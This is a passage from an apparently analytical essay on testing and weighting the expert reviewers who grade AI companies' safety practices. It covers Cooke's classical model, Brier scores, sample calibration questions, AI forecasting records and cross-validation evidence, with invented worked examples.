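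These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions about 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle bins and 5% in the highest. Call these expected shares $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$, and let $s_k$ be the share of the $N$ true values that actually fell in bin $k$. The relative entropy

$$I(s;p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

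is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they move apart. (An empty bin adds nothing.) If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, $2N\,I(s;p)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large a mismatch chance alone tends to produce. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large through bad luck:

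$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,I(s;p)\right).$$

Here are three invented reviewers who have each answered ten questions:

| Reviewer | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | $2N\,I(s;p)$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8.7 | 0.03 |

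For A, the two outer bins contribute 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.139 and the two middle bins 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.094. These sum to 0.044, which multiplied by 20 gives 0.89. A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten questions, because a perfect match would require 0.5 true values in each outer bin and 4.5 in each middle bin. B is badly overconfident, since B's 90% ranges contained the truth only four times in ten. C's ranges contained it eight times, but the truth was above C's median in nine cases out of ten, so C tends to guess too low.

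This score is the p-value of a statistical test, and researchers usually reject a hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. Cooke stresses in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* that he uses the p-value only to measure how well the data support an expert's probabilities, not to reject experts.

### Information, weights and the cutoff

The classical model scores how narrow experts' ranges are as well as their accuracy, because experts can score reasonably well on accuracy with ranges too wide to be useful. For example, an expert whose ranges are so wide that they contain all ten true values, five on each side of the median, still has an accuracy of 0.55.

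For each question, the convenor finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The convenor then spreads the expert's probability evenly within each bin and compares the result with a flat spread over the whole interval. If $r_{ik}$ is the share of question $i$'s interval that bin $k$ takes up, the information score is

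$$\text{information} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}.$$

Suppose the interval for the risk report runs from 0 to 100 days. The expert who answered 20, 30 and 50 has bins that cover 20%, 10%, 20% and 50% of it, which gives an information score of 0.86 on this question. A colleague who answered 10, 30 and 70 gets 0.29. Neither score depends on when the report came out, so anyone can raise their information score by moving their percentiles closer together. Only the accuracy score can reveal this.

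The information score also depends on the rest of the panel. If a third expert's extreme answer had doubled the interval to 200 days, the scores would have been 1.50 and 0.91. The first expert's score would then have been less than twice the second's, instead of about three times, though neither had changed an answer. Cooke warns that this dependence makes information scores incomparable across studies.

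An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, subject to a cutoff $\alpha$:

$$w = \begin{cases} \text{accuracy} \times \text{information} & \text{if accuracy} \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The convenor divides each expert's weight by the total and uses the results to average the experts' probability distributions on the questions without known answers. If A has an information score of 1.0 and B, whose ranges are narrower, has 2.0, then A's weight is 0.83 and B's is 0.0036, so B gets 0.4% of the total. With a cutoff of 0.05, B gets no weight.

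B would have needed an information score about 460 times A's to earn the same weight. Cooke intends accuracy to dominate in this way, and calls it a fast function and information a slow one. Information mostly affects how the weight is divided between experts with similar calibration.

Cooke includes the cutoff to encourage honest answers rather than to set a pass mark. With it, experts can get the best long-run score only by stating what they really believe. This requirement doesn't determine where the cutoff should be, so the convenor tries different values, pools the experts' answers under each, and scores each pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. The convenor then keeps the cutoff that gives the pool the highest product of accuracy and information. Experts with good scores often end up with no weight, which Cooke takes to mean that a smaller group already covers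 what they had to contribute.

### How much ten questions can reveal

Most studies that use the classical model ask about ten calibration questions, which is enough to catch only gross miscalibration. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated a severely overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time. On ten questions, this expert's accuracy score was below 0.05 only 54% of the time, and in 14% of comparisons it was higher than a perfectly calibrated expert's. With five questions, the figures were 36% and 24%. The overconfident expert's average score fell below 0.05 only with 17 or more questions. Even with 50 questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time is statistically indistinguishable from a perfectly calibrated one.

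According to Cooke, only 140 of 530 experts in 49 studies from 2006 to 2019 would have passed a test at the 5% level, and the scores of the best and worst experts in a study generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. If safety reviewers performed like these experts, a panel of seven would contain about two who scored at least 0.05, and would have a 12% chance of containing none.

Some of those failures may reflect the questions more than the experts. The formula treats the questions as independent, but their answers often share a cause. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that when one surprise moves many of the true values in the same direction, even a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score. In his simulations, the usual formula rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts in a test that should reject 5%.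 In three social-science studies, one on political violence, one on terrorism and conflict, and one on oil markets and economic growth, he estimated that 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. He adds that conclusions about individual experts depend on how one models the dependence.

This could have happened to Reviewer C. Suppose all ten questions concerned AI benchmarks in a year when progress was faster than almost anyone had expected. Low guesses on all ten would then be closer to one mistake than to ten. The simplest correction, according to Calleo, is to replace $N$ in the formula with the effective number of independent questions. If C's ten questions count as six independent ones, C's accuracy rises from 0.03 to 0.16, well above a cutoff of 0.05.

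Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In Calleo's model, if the correlation between any two questions is at least $\rho$, the effective number of questions in the usual four-bin format can't exceed about $3.7/\rho$, however many the convenor asks. At a correlation of 0.25, that limit is about 15.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites decision analyst Robert Clemen's suggestion that the classical method probably needs more than ten calibration questions. Hemming and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 questions a day, so 18 calibration questions would take a whole day before the reviewers had graded any developers.

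### Yes-or-no forecasts and the Brier score

Many forecasts about companies have only two possible outcomes, and reviewers can answer them with a single probability. The usual test for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1.

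Suppose two reviewers forecast whether three companies will publish their promised reports by 31 March. The first says 90%, 80% and 90%, and the second says 60% each time. The first two companies publish and the third doesn't. The first reviewer's score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.81)/3 = 0.29, and the second's is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.36)/3 = 0.23. The first reviewer was closer to the truth on two of the three forecasts, but the confident miss on the third made their score worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time.

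Luck also strongly affects scores on short tests. A reviewer who always gives 80% confidence, and is right 80% of the time, will still score worse than the coin flip on 12% of ten-question tests.

The score is hard for lay readers to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI models predict events, now converts it to a scale on which 50% means coin-flip guessing and 100% means perfect foresight, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The conversion doesn't change anyone's rank.

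Cooke strongly discourages judging experts by adding up such scores. He imagines two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days, giving a 5% chance on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. It rains on 5% of the first forecaster's 5% days, 15% of the 15% days, and so on. It never rains when the second forecaster says 45% or lower, and always rains when the second says 55% or higher. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is very poorly calibrated, but the second gets the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17 (lower is better).

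But I doubt most convenors would prefer the first forecaster. The second separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, and a user who noticed the pattern could read every 55% as a certainty. However, a convenor with only ten or twenty forecasts per reviewer won't notice the pattern and will publish the 55%. The Brier score is fine for finding reviewers whose forecasts are useful. If the panel is going to publish its probabilities, the convenor should also check how often the things reviewers called 80% likely happened, pooling forecasts over several editions to have enough of them.

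### Drafting questions for safety graders

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, classify calibration questions by whether they ask about the future or the past, and whether they come from the panel's own subject or a neighbouring one. Predictions in the panel's own subject are the most desirable, and past facts from a neighbouring subject are the last resort. Most convenors settle for something in between. The experts shouldn't know the answers, but should know enough to give reasonably narrow ranges.

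A convenor could consider questions like these for people who grade AI companies. Leakage here means that a reviewer may already know the answer, and gaming means that someone can change the result without improving anyone's judgement or conduct.

| Draft question | Relevance | Leakage | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many days after its next major release will the company publish its promised risk report? | High | Low, unless a reviewer advises the company | The company can rush out a thin report |
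| What percentage of harmful requests will its main model refuse in an outside test that isn't public yet? | Medium, since it concerns the model more than the company's practices | The testers' colleagues may know | The company can train on a public test |
| What percentage of its technical staff will the company report, in a survey, as working mainly on safety? | Fairly high | Former staff can guess closely | The company can define safety work broadly |
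| What will the company score in the next Foundation Model Transparency Index? | Medium, since it concerns openness | Low until publication | The company can put more effort into its own report |
| What percentage of the commitments listed in an earlier AI Safety Index had the companies kept a year later? | Very high | High, since reviewers follow the news | A reviewer can look it up |
| How many safety incidents will the company disclose in the next six months? | Lower than it looks | Low | The company can stay silent |

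I would use the first four, use the fifth with care and drop the sixth. A reviewer who correctly predicts that a secretive company will disclose nothing has shown knowledge of how open the company is, not how safe it is. The question also doesn't fit the percentile format well. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower whole number the expert can give as the 5th percentile is zero, which would imply a one-in-20 chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. Most companies disclose few incidents, so reviewers would have the same problem. Questions answered in days, percentages or scores out of 100 work better.

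The risk-report question also has no true value to score against if the company never publishes. The convenor can set a closing date and, if no report has appeared by then, count the true value as above the 95th percentile for any reviewer whose 95th percentile is earlier than that date. If a reviewer's 95th percentile is later, nobody can tell which bin the true value belongs in, and the convenor may have to drop the question for the whole panel.

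The question about past commitments is the closest to what the grades cover, which is whether companies do what they said. But every reviewer already knows that several large developers weakened their pledges to pause, so the convenor would have to pick less famous commitments, and two staff members would have to decide separately whether the company had kept each one. Even then, a reviewer working at home could search for the answers. A convenor who combines the test with IDEA, which allows such searches, should rely on predictions, because nobody can look up the outcomes yet.

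The transparency index is a better source of questions than SaferAI's next ratings because it mostly counts disclosures. Asking what rating SaferAI will give the company would test whether reviewers can predict another grader's opinions, and a reviewer who thinks SaferAI is wrong would lose marks for disagreeing.

The schedule of the Future of Life Institute's Index would make several of these questions easy to include. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff picked the companies using an April ranking and gathered evidence until 3 June. If the institute had recruited its reviewers by April and asked them then to predict the survey answers and benchmark results, its staff would have collected the true values over the next two months. The reviewers would have answered before they received the grading sheets, which contain the same facts. Hanea and Nane warn that briefing material containing the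 answers invalidates the test.

They also recommend consulting a couple of specialists while writing the questions. Those specialists then can't serve on the panel, which is a real drawback in a field this small. They advise balancing the questions across the specialisms involved, so a convenor should include questions on security testing, company governance and public disclosure. Variety also helps with the problem of shared causes. If the risk-report question were asked about all nine companies, a single new law could change all nine answers at once, so it would be better to ask each question about two companies.

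### What AI experts have got right and wrong

A convenor might think the test unnecessary for professors of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's results suggest otherwise.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts from 169 people, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events in general. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers are now known. AI models did much better than the forecasters had expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Specialists had given the results that occurred probabilities of 21.4% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 43.5% on QuALITY, and superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical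 Olympiad, a result that specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

An event given a 25% chance can happen without the forecast being wrong. It is more worrying that four forecasts in a row were too low, although they probably share one cause, the general speed of AI progress, and so count for less than four independent misses. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the specialists' median forecast had been $3.50. Because experts err in both directions, a convenor can't correct their forecasts by a fixed amount.

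Knowing a subject helped to some extent. The specialists gave the AI results a higher probability than the superforecasters did, and both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But across the resolved questions, the specialists were no more accurate in their own field than the superforecasters, and individuals in either group failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend formula either.

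More recent forecasts have the same weakness. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, executives, policy researchers and economists every month. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. That makes the score a rough measure of ability, but it still came about five years earlier than forecast.

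In spring 2026 the panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. The median expert expected the longest horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the model covered most of the predicted rise more than seven months before the end of the year.

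These are medians, and a median that is too low doesn't prove that the experts' ranges were too narrow. An expert could have given a median of 14% and a 95th percentile of 40%. Scoring calibration properly would require every expert's percentiles on many questions. Other forecasting results have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were about right for two benchmarks and fairly close for two more. They were far off only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Its author guesses that this was partly because some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend.

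Safety graders need to forecast well, because a slow safety plan will seem adequate to a reviewer who expects dangerous capabilities in ten years but not to one who expects them next year. The institute's results don't show whether AI experts are better at predicting what companies will do than what models will do. A convenor could easily find out by adding two dummy reviewers to the test, one that assumes each company will do what it did last time and one that extends the trend. If the panel can't beat them, its forecasts of company conduct add little.

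### Does skill on facts carry over?

The classical model assumes that people who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the questions that matter. This is a strong assumption for safety grades, because estimating how long a company will take to publish a report is a different task from judging whether the safeguards in the report are enough, and a reviewer could be excellent at one and poor at the other. Nobody can check the assumption for value judgements, which have no true answer.

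The available evidence partly supports this objection. Hanea and Nane see no reason to believe that good performance on one kind of task carries over to another, and they cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. They therefore want calibration questions in exactly the same format as the real ones. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a related difficulty with forecasting tournaments, where feedback on extreme risks comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared its forecasters' short-run accuracy with their views on long-run risks, the correlations were all close to zero.

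That last result shows that, in that group at least, a test of short-run accuracy wouldn't have favoured either the worried or the unworried. This could somewhat reassure a company that suspects a grading panel of using such a test to tilt its grades towards alarm, though the test couldn't show which camp to believe. The result also doesn't prove that accurate forecasters are no better at judging long-run risks, because nobody knows yet who is right about them.

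I think calibration questions should be used to test only the factual parts of a reviewer's judgement. Suppose a reviewer finds a safety committee's veto adequate because they estimate a 2% chance per year that the chief executive will overrule it. If events this reviewer calls 2% likely happen a quarter of the time, the grade rests on a bad estimate, whatever one thinks of the reviewer's values. The convenor can ask every reviewer to write down the two or three probabilities that most affect their grade, and draw the calibration questions from the same kinds of event. These questions would not test the part of the grade that comes from the reviewer's tolerance for risk.

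If a reviewer's 90% ranges keep missing the correct answers, the convenor has a reason to discount the confidence that reviewer expresses elsewhere, though this too assumes that some of the overconfidence carries over to other judgements. A good score is a much weaker reason to trust the reviewer's standards. The convenor could also use a few unscored practice questions with immediate feedback to teach reviewers to widen their ranges. Cooke wants experts who don't need to learn from the exercise, but few people are qualified to sit on a safety panel, so it can't be as selective.

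An audit could test something closer to the grading judgement itself. Reviewers who spread percentages over the grades they would give after reading a company's internal documents are forecasting their own grades. If a company let them in for an audit, they could read the documents, grade again, and compare the new grade with the percentages. A reviewer who put 80% on a C and ended up at an F for company after company would learn that their forecasts were unreliable, which a survey could not show them. Nobody seems to have tried this. It needs cooperative companies, and a reviewer with indefensible standards could pass easily by applying them consistently.

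## Whether to weight graders by their test results

A convenor who has tested the reviewers knows which of them gave accurate and narrow ranges, and must decide whether to give those reviewers more weight. Cooke has argued since the 1980s that convenors should. His critics reply that a short test measures expertise too poorly to justify unequal weights. Both sides rely largely on the same collection of past studies, so much of the dispute is about how to interpret those studies.

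### The first 45 panels

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) collects 45 panels that used the classical model, on subjects from nuclear accidents to option trading. For each panel, it compares the performance-weighted pool, the equal-weighted pool and the best single expert, and scores all three on the calibration questions by the product of accuracy and information.

The performance-weighted pool outperformed both the equal-weighted pool and the best expert in 27 panels. In another 15 it was identical to the best expert, because one person had received all the weight. The equal-weighted pool did best once, in a panel on ammonia, and the best expert twice. The equal-weighted pool was usually a little less accurate and much less informative, but it rarely failed badly. Its accuracy score was 0.05 or lower in seven panels, compared with 12 panels for the best expert.

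These comparisons are in-sample, meaning they use the same questions to set the weights and to test the result. This makes performance weighting look better than it is, even if all the experts are equally good. Suppose seven reviewers have identical skill. On any ten questions, some of them will do better by luck and get more weight, so the weighted pool will look good on those ten questions but have no advantage on the next ten.

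Cross-validation reduces this problem by scoring the pools on questions that weren't used to set the weights. With ten calibration questions, the analyst might set the weights using eight, score the pools on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. A true out-of-sample test would score the pools on the questions the panel met to answer, but this is seldom possible because people mostly consult experts about things they can't observe.

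In the one panel of the 45 that came close, five employees of a Dutch property investor estimated 16 office-rent indices as a test, and the rents of the firm's own buildings, which became known a year later. Performance weighting gave all the weight to one portfolio manager. Across all 31 quantities, the performance-weighted pool had an accuracy of 0.82 and the equal-weighted pool 0.005. This is not a clean comparison, because 16 of the 31 were the test questions used to set the weights. The equal-weighted medians were also slightly closer to the true values.

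Nobody can run even this test on a safety grade, and cross-validation can show only that skill on some calibration questions carries over to others.

### What cross-validation found

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. When they used the same questions to set the weights and to score the combined judgments, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 studies, and its combined score was typically 3.4 times as high. When they set the weights on 80% of the questions and scored the combined judgments on the rest, performance weighting still won in 26 studies, but its combined score was typically only 1.4 times as high. If the two methods were equally good, that many wins would have a probability of 0.001.

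The remaining advantage of performance weighting came from narrower ranges. On the hidden questions, the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones, but their accuracy scores were about three quarters as high. Multiplying the two scores favors performance weighting, though a convenor who would rather publish a wide range that is usually right could reasonably prefer equal weighting.

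The number of wins also depends on how many questions the analyst holds out for testing. Performance weighting won 26 studies when the analyst used 70% or 80% of the questions to set the weights, but only 19 or 20 with 20% to 40%, and 23 when the results were averaged over all the splits. Colson and Cooke sensibly prefer 80% because the weights are fairly stable by then and resemble those of the full study. But in a ten-question study, that leaves two questions for judging the pools, so the accuracy score can take only five different values.

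Results for single studies are erratic. Equal weighting beat performance weighting in-sample in only one study, on enrolment in children's health insurance in Nebraska. Performance weighting there gave all the weight to one of four experts, whose accuracy was 0.03, yet it did better than equal weighting under cross-validation. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weighting was well ahead in-sample but scored less than half as much as equal weighting on the hidden questions. A convenor with one panel can't assume that a good in-sample result will hold.

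The database has since grown to 49 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of them under cross-validation, by a typical factor of 1.6. The factor was 2.0 in studies where one expert received all the weight and 1.4 in the others. The method therefore had its largest advantage when it disregarded every expert but one, which will matter for a panel of prominent people.

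In 2018 Colson and Cooke reported that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate. Equal-weighted pools of these mostly overconfident experts do much better than their members, so low individual accuracy alone doesn't justify weighting. In the 33 studies, only one equal-weighted pool and two performance-weighted pools had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. Averaging the distributions of experts who disagree produces a wide range, which makes up for much of their individual overconfidence.

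Weights add even less if the convenor only wants a best guess. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equal-weighted pool, which averages the experts' whole distributions. The weights themselves therefore cut the error by only about 11%, apparently in-sample. For one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to 200. Most of the gain came from asking for ranges and pooling them as whole distributions, which a convenor can do without testing anyone.

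### Clemen's objection

Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the classical model works outside its own calibration questions. In 2008 he took 14 of the studies, removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and predicted the removed question. Performance weighting won nine of the 14, which chance could easily explain. Lin and Cheng applied the same test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting, but found none with 40.

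Cooke's reply is that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Imagine two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pool says 50%. Now hide one of the tails. The remaining tosses favour the first expert four to one, the pool's probability of heads rises to 68%, and the hidden tail gets only 32%. Hiding a head does the same in reverse. Over all ten tosses, the likelihood of the hidden results comes out at about 1% of what a fair test would give:

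$$\left(\frac{0.32}{0.5}\right)^{10} \approx 0.01.$$

Hiding a question generally takes weight away from the people who answered it well. Colson and Cooke add that Lin and Cheng's figures differ a good deal from the published ones, and that nobody reported checking Lin and Cheng's program against the standard software.

The bias is real and weakens Clemen's result, but the reply depends on weights that change sharply when a single question is removed. Cooke gives an example from a study of how radioactive material disperses in air, with eight experts and 23 calibration questions. With all the questions, one expert had 77% of the weight and another had 23%. When he removed one question at a time, the first expert's share ranged from 41% to 100% and the second's from 0% to 59%, so a convenor who left out one of those questions could have published a different pooled result.

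Testing on larger hidden sets avoids much of the bias, and performance weighting usually wins these tests. Cooke split 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other, and performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues ran every possible split of 62 studies, and performance weighting won in 45 of them. The performance-weighted median was also closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions, but these predictions reuse the same few hundred questions, so the number of studies is a better guide to the strength of the evidence.

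### Small tests, chosen questions and missing experiments

Critics also doubt that ten questions can identify the better experts. The 2018 panel on melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, and Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them each received all the weight with some sets of questions and none with others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports performance weighting as a method but doesn't validate any particular set of weights. This matters if a company disputes its grade, because the grade depends on one particular set of weights.

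To test whether the differences between experts are just luck, they randomly reassigned the real answers in each of the 49 studies among made-up experts, a thousand times. If luck explained everything, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In 20 studies, the real panel's average accuracy exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, compared with the two or three studies expected from luck alone. They estimate that differences between experts may be luck in about a fifth of the studies.

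This is good evidence that some experts are persistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues also claim that it refutes the view that equal weights are at least as good, but that doesn't follow. Even when experts differ, a ten-question test can measure the difference so badly that weighting by the results does no better than equal weights. Only the cross-validation results directly test whether weighting helps, and they favour it by a moderate margin.

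Delphi researchers Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because reliable and valid measures of expertise are so hard to construct. One obvious way for such a measure to fail is through poorly chosen calibration questions. Cooke and Goossens describe a panel on space debris whose test asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random, so the questions tested knowledge that nobody had. Cooke and Goossens also cite work showing that performance on almanac questions doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field.

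They reply by asking whoever commissions the study whether an expert who was overconfident and wrong on the test should have as much influence as one who was accurate and informative. If the test is relevant, most people would say no. If no relevant test exists, they say the analyst should give up on reaching consensus through test performance and settle for another goal, such as surveying expert opinion. Under this rule, a panel shouldn't use performance weights for its value judgements.

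The lack of controlled experiments doesn't weaken the comparison between the two pools. Both use the same answers from the same people, so any difference between their scores must come from the weights. But problem owners commissioned these studies for practical reasons, and the analysts who chose the questions often had an interest in the method. Cooke or his collaborators ran many of the studies and wrote most of the favourable analyses. Reweighting old answers cannot show whether other analysts, choosing other questions for the same experts, would have given the most weight to the same people.

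A safety index could test this with little effort. The convenor would write 20 forecasts about company conduct, have every reviewer answer all of them, and then randomly pick ten to set the weights. A few months later, the convenor would use the other ten to check whether the weights had helped. Over several editions, the results would provide evidence about safety reviewers, which the 49 studies of volcanoes, food poisoning and child health insurance can't provide.

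### Seven prominent reviewers

This example uses the invented panel that graded a safety committee's power to stop a release, with its second-round grades. Each reviewer has also answered ten calibration questions, and the convenor sets a cutoff of 0.05. Two reviewers pass, about as many as one would expect from past studies.

| Reviewer | Field | Grade | Accuracy | Information | Share of weight |
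|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Biosecurity | C | 0.03 | 1.2 | 0% |
| Birch | Machine learning | B | 0.10 | 1.7 | 20% |
| Cedar | Security testing | C | 0.006 | 1.6 | 0% |
| Elm | Company law | C | 0.01 | 1.1 | 0% |
| Fir | Cyber attacks | C | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Oak | Risk analysis | D | 0.68 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Hazel | Public policy | D | 0.001 | 1.8 | 0% |

With equal weights the company's score is 1.86, a C-. With performance weights, most of the weight goes to Oak and the score is 1.40, a D+. If one true value had landed just above Oak's 95th percentile instead of just below, Oak's accuracy would have been 0.24, Birch's share of the weight would have doubled to 41%, and the score would have been 1.83, a C- again. The convenor's search for the best cutoff might also have dropped Birch and left Oak as the only grader, giving the company a D. The search left a single expert in a third of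 Cooke and Goossens's panels.

Concentrating the weight also throws away most of what averaging does. If reviewers' errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, a weighted average of their grades has variance

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2\right],$$

where $w_i$ is reviewer $i$'s share. The sum of squared shares is 1/7 for equal weights and 0.68 for the weights above. With the earlier invented figures of 0.50 for the variance and 0.3 for the correlation, the standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.62. Weighting pays only if the favoured reviewers grade much more accurately than the rest. For Oak alone to be more precise than an average of seven typical reviewers, Oak's error variance would have to be under 40% of theirs. Ten questions about publication dates and benchmark scores can't establish that.

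Losing the other five also narrows the panel's expertise. Ash is the only biosecurity specialist, so if the panel judges safeguards against biological weapons, zero weights can't be defended on the grounds that the remaining experts already cover what the others know. That defence may hold for five engineers who all study the same gas pipe. Ash may be overconfident about how long companies take to publish reports and still be the only person who notices that a threat model leaves out the most dangerous step. A convenor could test and weight graders separately in each domain, but at ten questions per domain, the six domains of the Future of Life Institute's Index would need 60 questions.

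Whether the public would accept such a grade depends partly on what the panel is for. Cooke and Goossens distinguish rational consensus, in which everyone agrees to a method before knowing its result, from political consensus, in which each interested group gets equal weight. European and American nuclear regulators chose equal weights for a large set of accident studies because they wanted every group represented. A safety index needs some of both, because it is meant to be a measurement but also draws authority from the range of people who took part. Readers who see seven graders named will assume that all seven helped decide the grade.

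The reviewers might also object to being scored. Cooke and Goossens tell clients who worry about this that they have scored experts many times and the experts like it. But their experts were mostly natural scientists and engineers, whose scores were published without their names. On a panel of seven well-known people, readers would try to guess who had received a score as low as 0.001, even if the scores were anonymous.

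An expert's reputation is not a good substitute for test results. In *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang tried weights based on experts' standing in their social network. These beat equal weights in most studies but sometimes produced unacceptably inaccurate pooled estimates. A convenor who recruits only prominent people is already using a crude form of reputation weighting, since everybody else gets a weight of zero. Forecasting tournaments can be more selective because they have more people to choose from. According to an article in Resources, the Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters from the top 2% of more than 3,000 people, whereas science panels usually start with about ten.

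### Four ways to use the results

On the invented panel, the rules lead to three different letters.

| Rule | Reviewers who count | Score | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 7 | 1.86 | C- |
| Equal weights, test results published | 7 | 1.86 | C- |
| Exclusion below 0.05, equal weights for the rest | 2 | 2.00 | C |
| Full performance weighting | 2 | 1.40 | D+ |

Equal weights are easy to explain and use the whole range of expertise. Nobody can accuse the convenor of picking test questions that favour one camp. Past studies suggest that an equally weighted pool will usually be reasonably calibrated, but a convenor who never tests the panel cannot know whether its pool is.

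The convenor can weight graders equally and still publish their test results. It can score the pooled forecasts as if they came from one more expert and print the result next to the grades, with individual scores under code names or only as a spread. Readers can then see whether the panel understands the companies it grades. This is also defensible under the classical model, since Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the pool's calibration is acceptable. If the pool does badly, the convenor would have to either publish grades from a panel that failed its test or have said beforehand that it would publish no forecasts after a failure.

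Excluding people who score below a cutoff resembles a licensing exam, which the public understands, and it gives everyone who passes equal weight. But a cutoff of 0.05 would remove most members of a typical panel. A cutoff of 0.001 would mostly exclude people whose 90% ranges miss about half or more of the true values, and it would keep all seven members of the invented panel. Announcing the cutoff when recruiting would let people decline without embarrassment. Exclusion works better during recruiting than during grading, because the convenor can still replace a biosecurity specialist who fails.

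Full weighting has the best record on questions that resemble the test. It makes most sense for forecasts, such as how many days a company will take to publish its risk report, because the convenor can later check whether the weights helped. Even there, the gain depends on having at least one very good forecaster. In the 49 studies, the gain was about 2.1 times where the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5 and 1.2 times elsewhere. Colson and Cooke suggest that a convenor might use equal weights when performance weights do better in-sample but worse under cross-validation.

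These considerations favour different rules for different parts of the same index. Value judgements would get equal weights, with the panel's test results reported alongside, and forecasts would get performance weights if cross-validation supports them. The convenor has to publish the rule for each kind of question before the first grade comes in. Otherwise a company with a D+ will point out that a different weighting of the same seven reviewers' answers could have given it a C.

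## Whether a second panel would give the same grades

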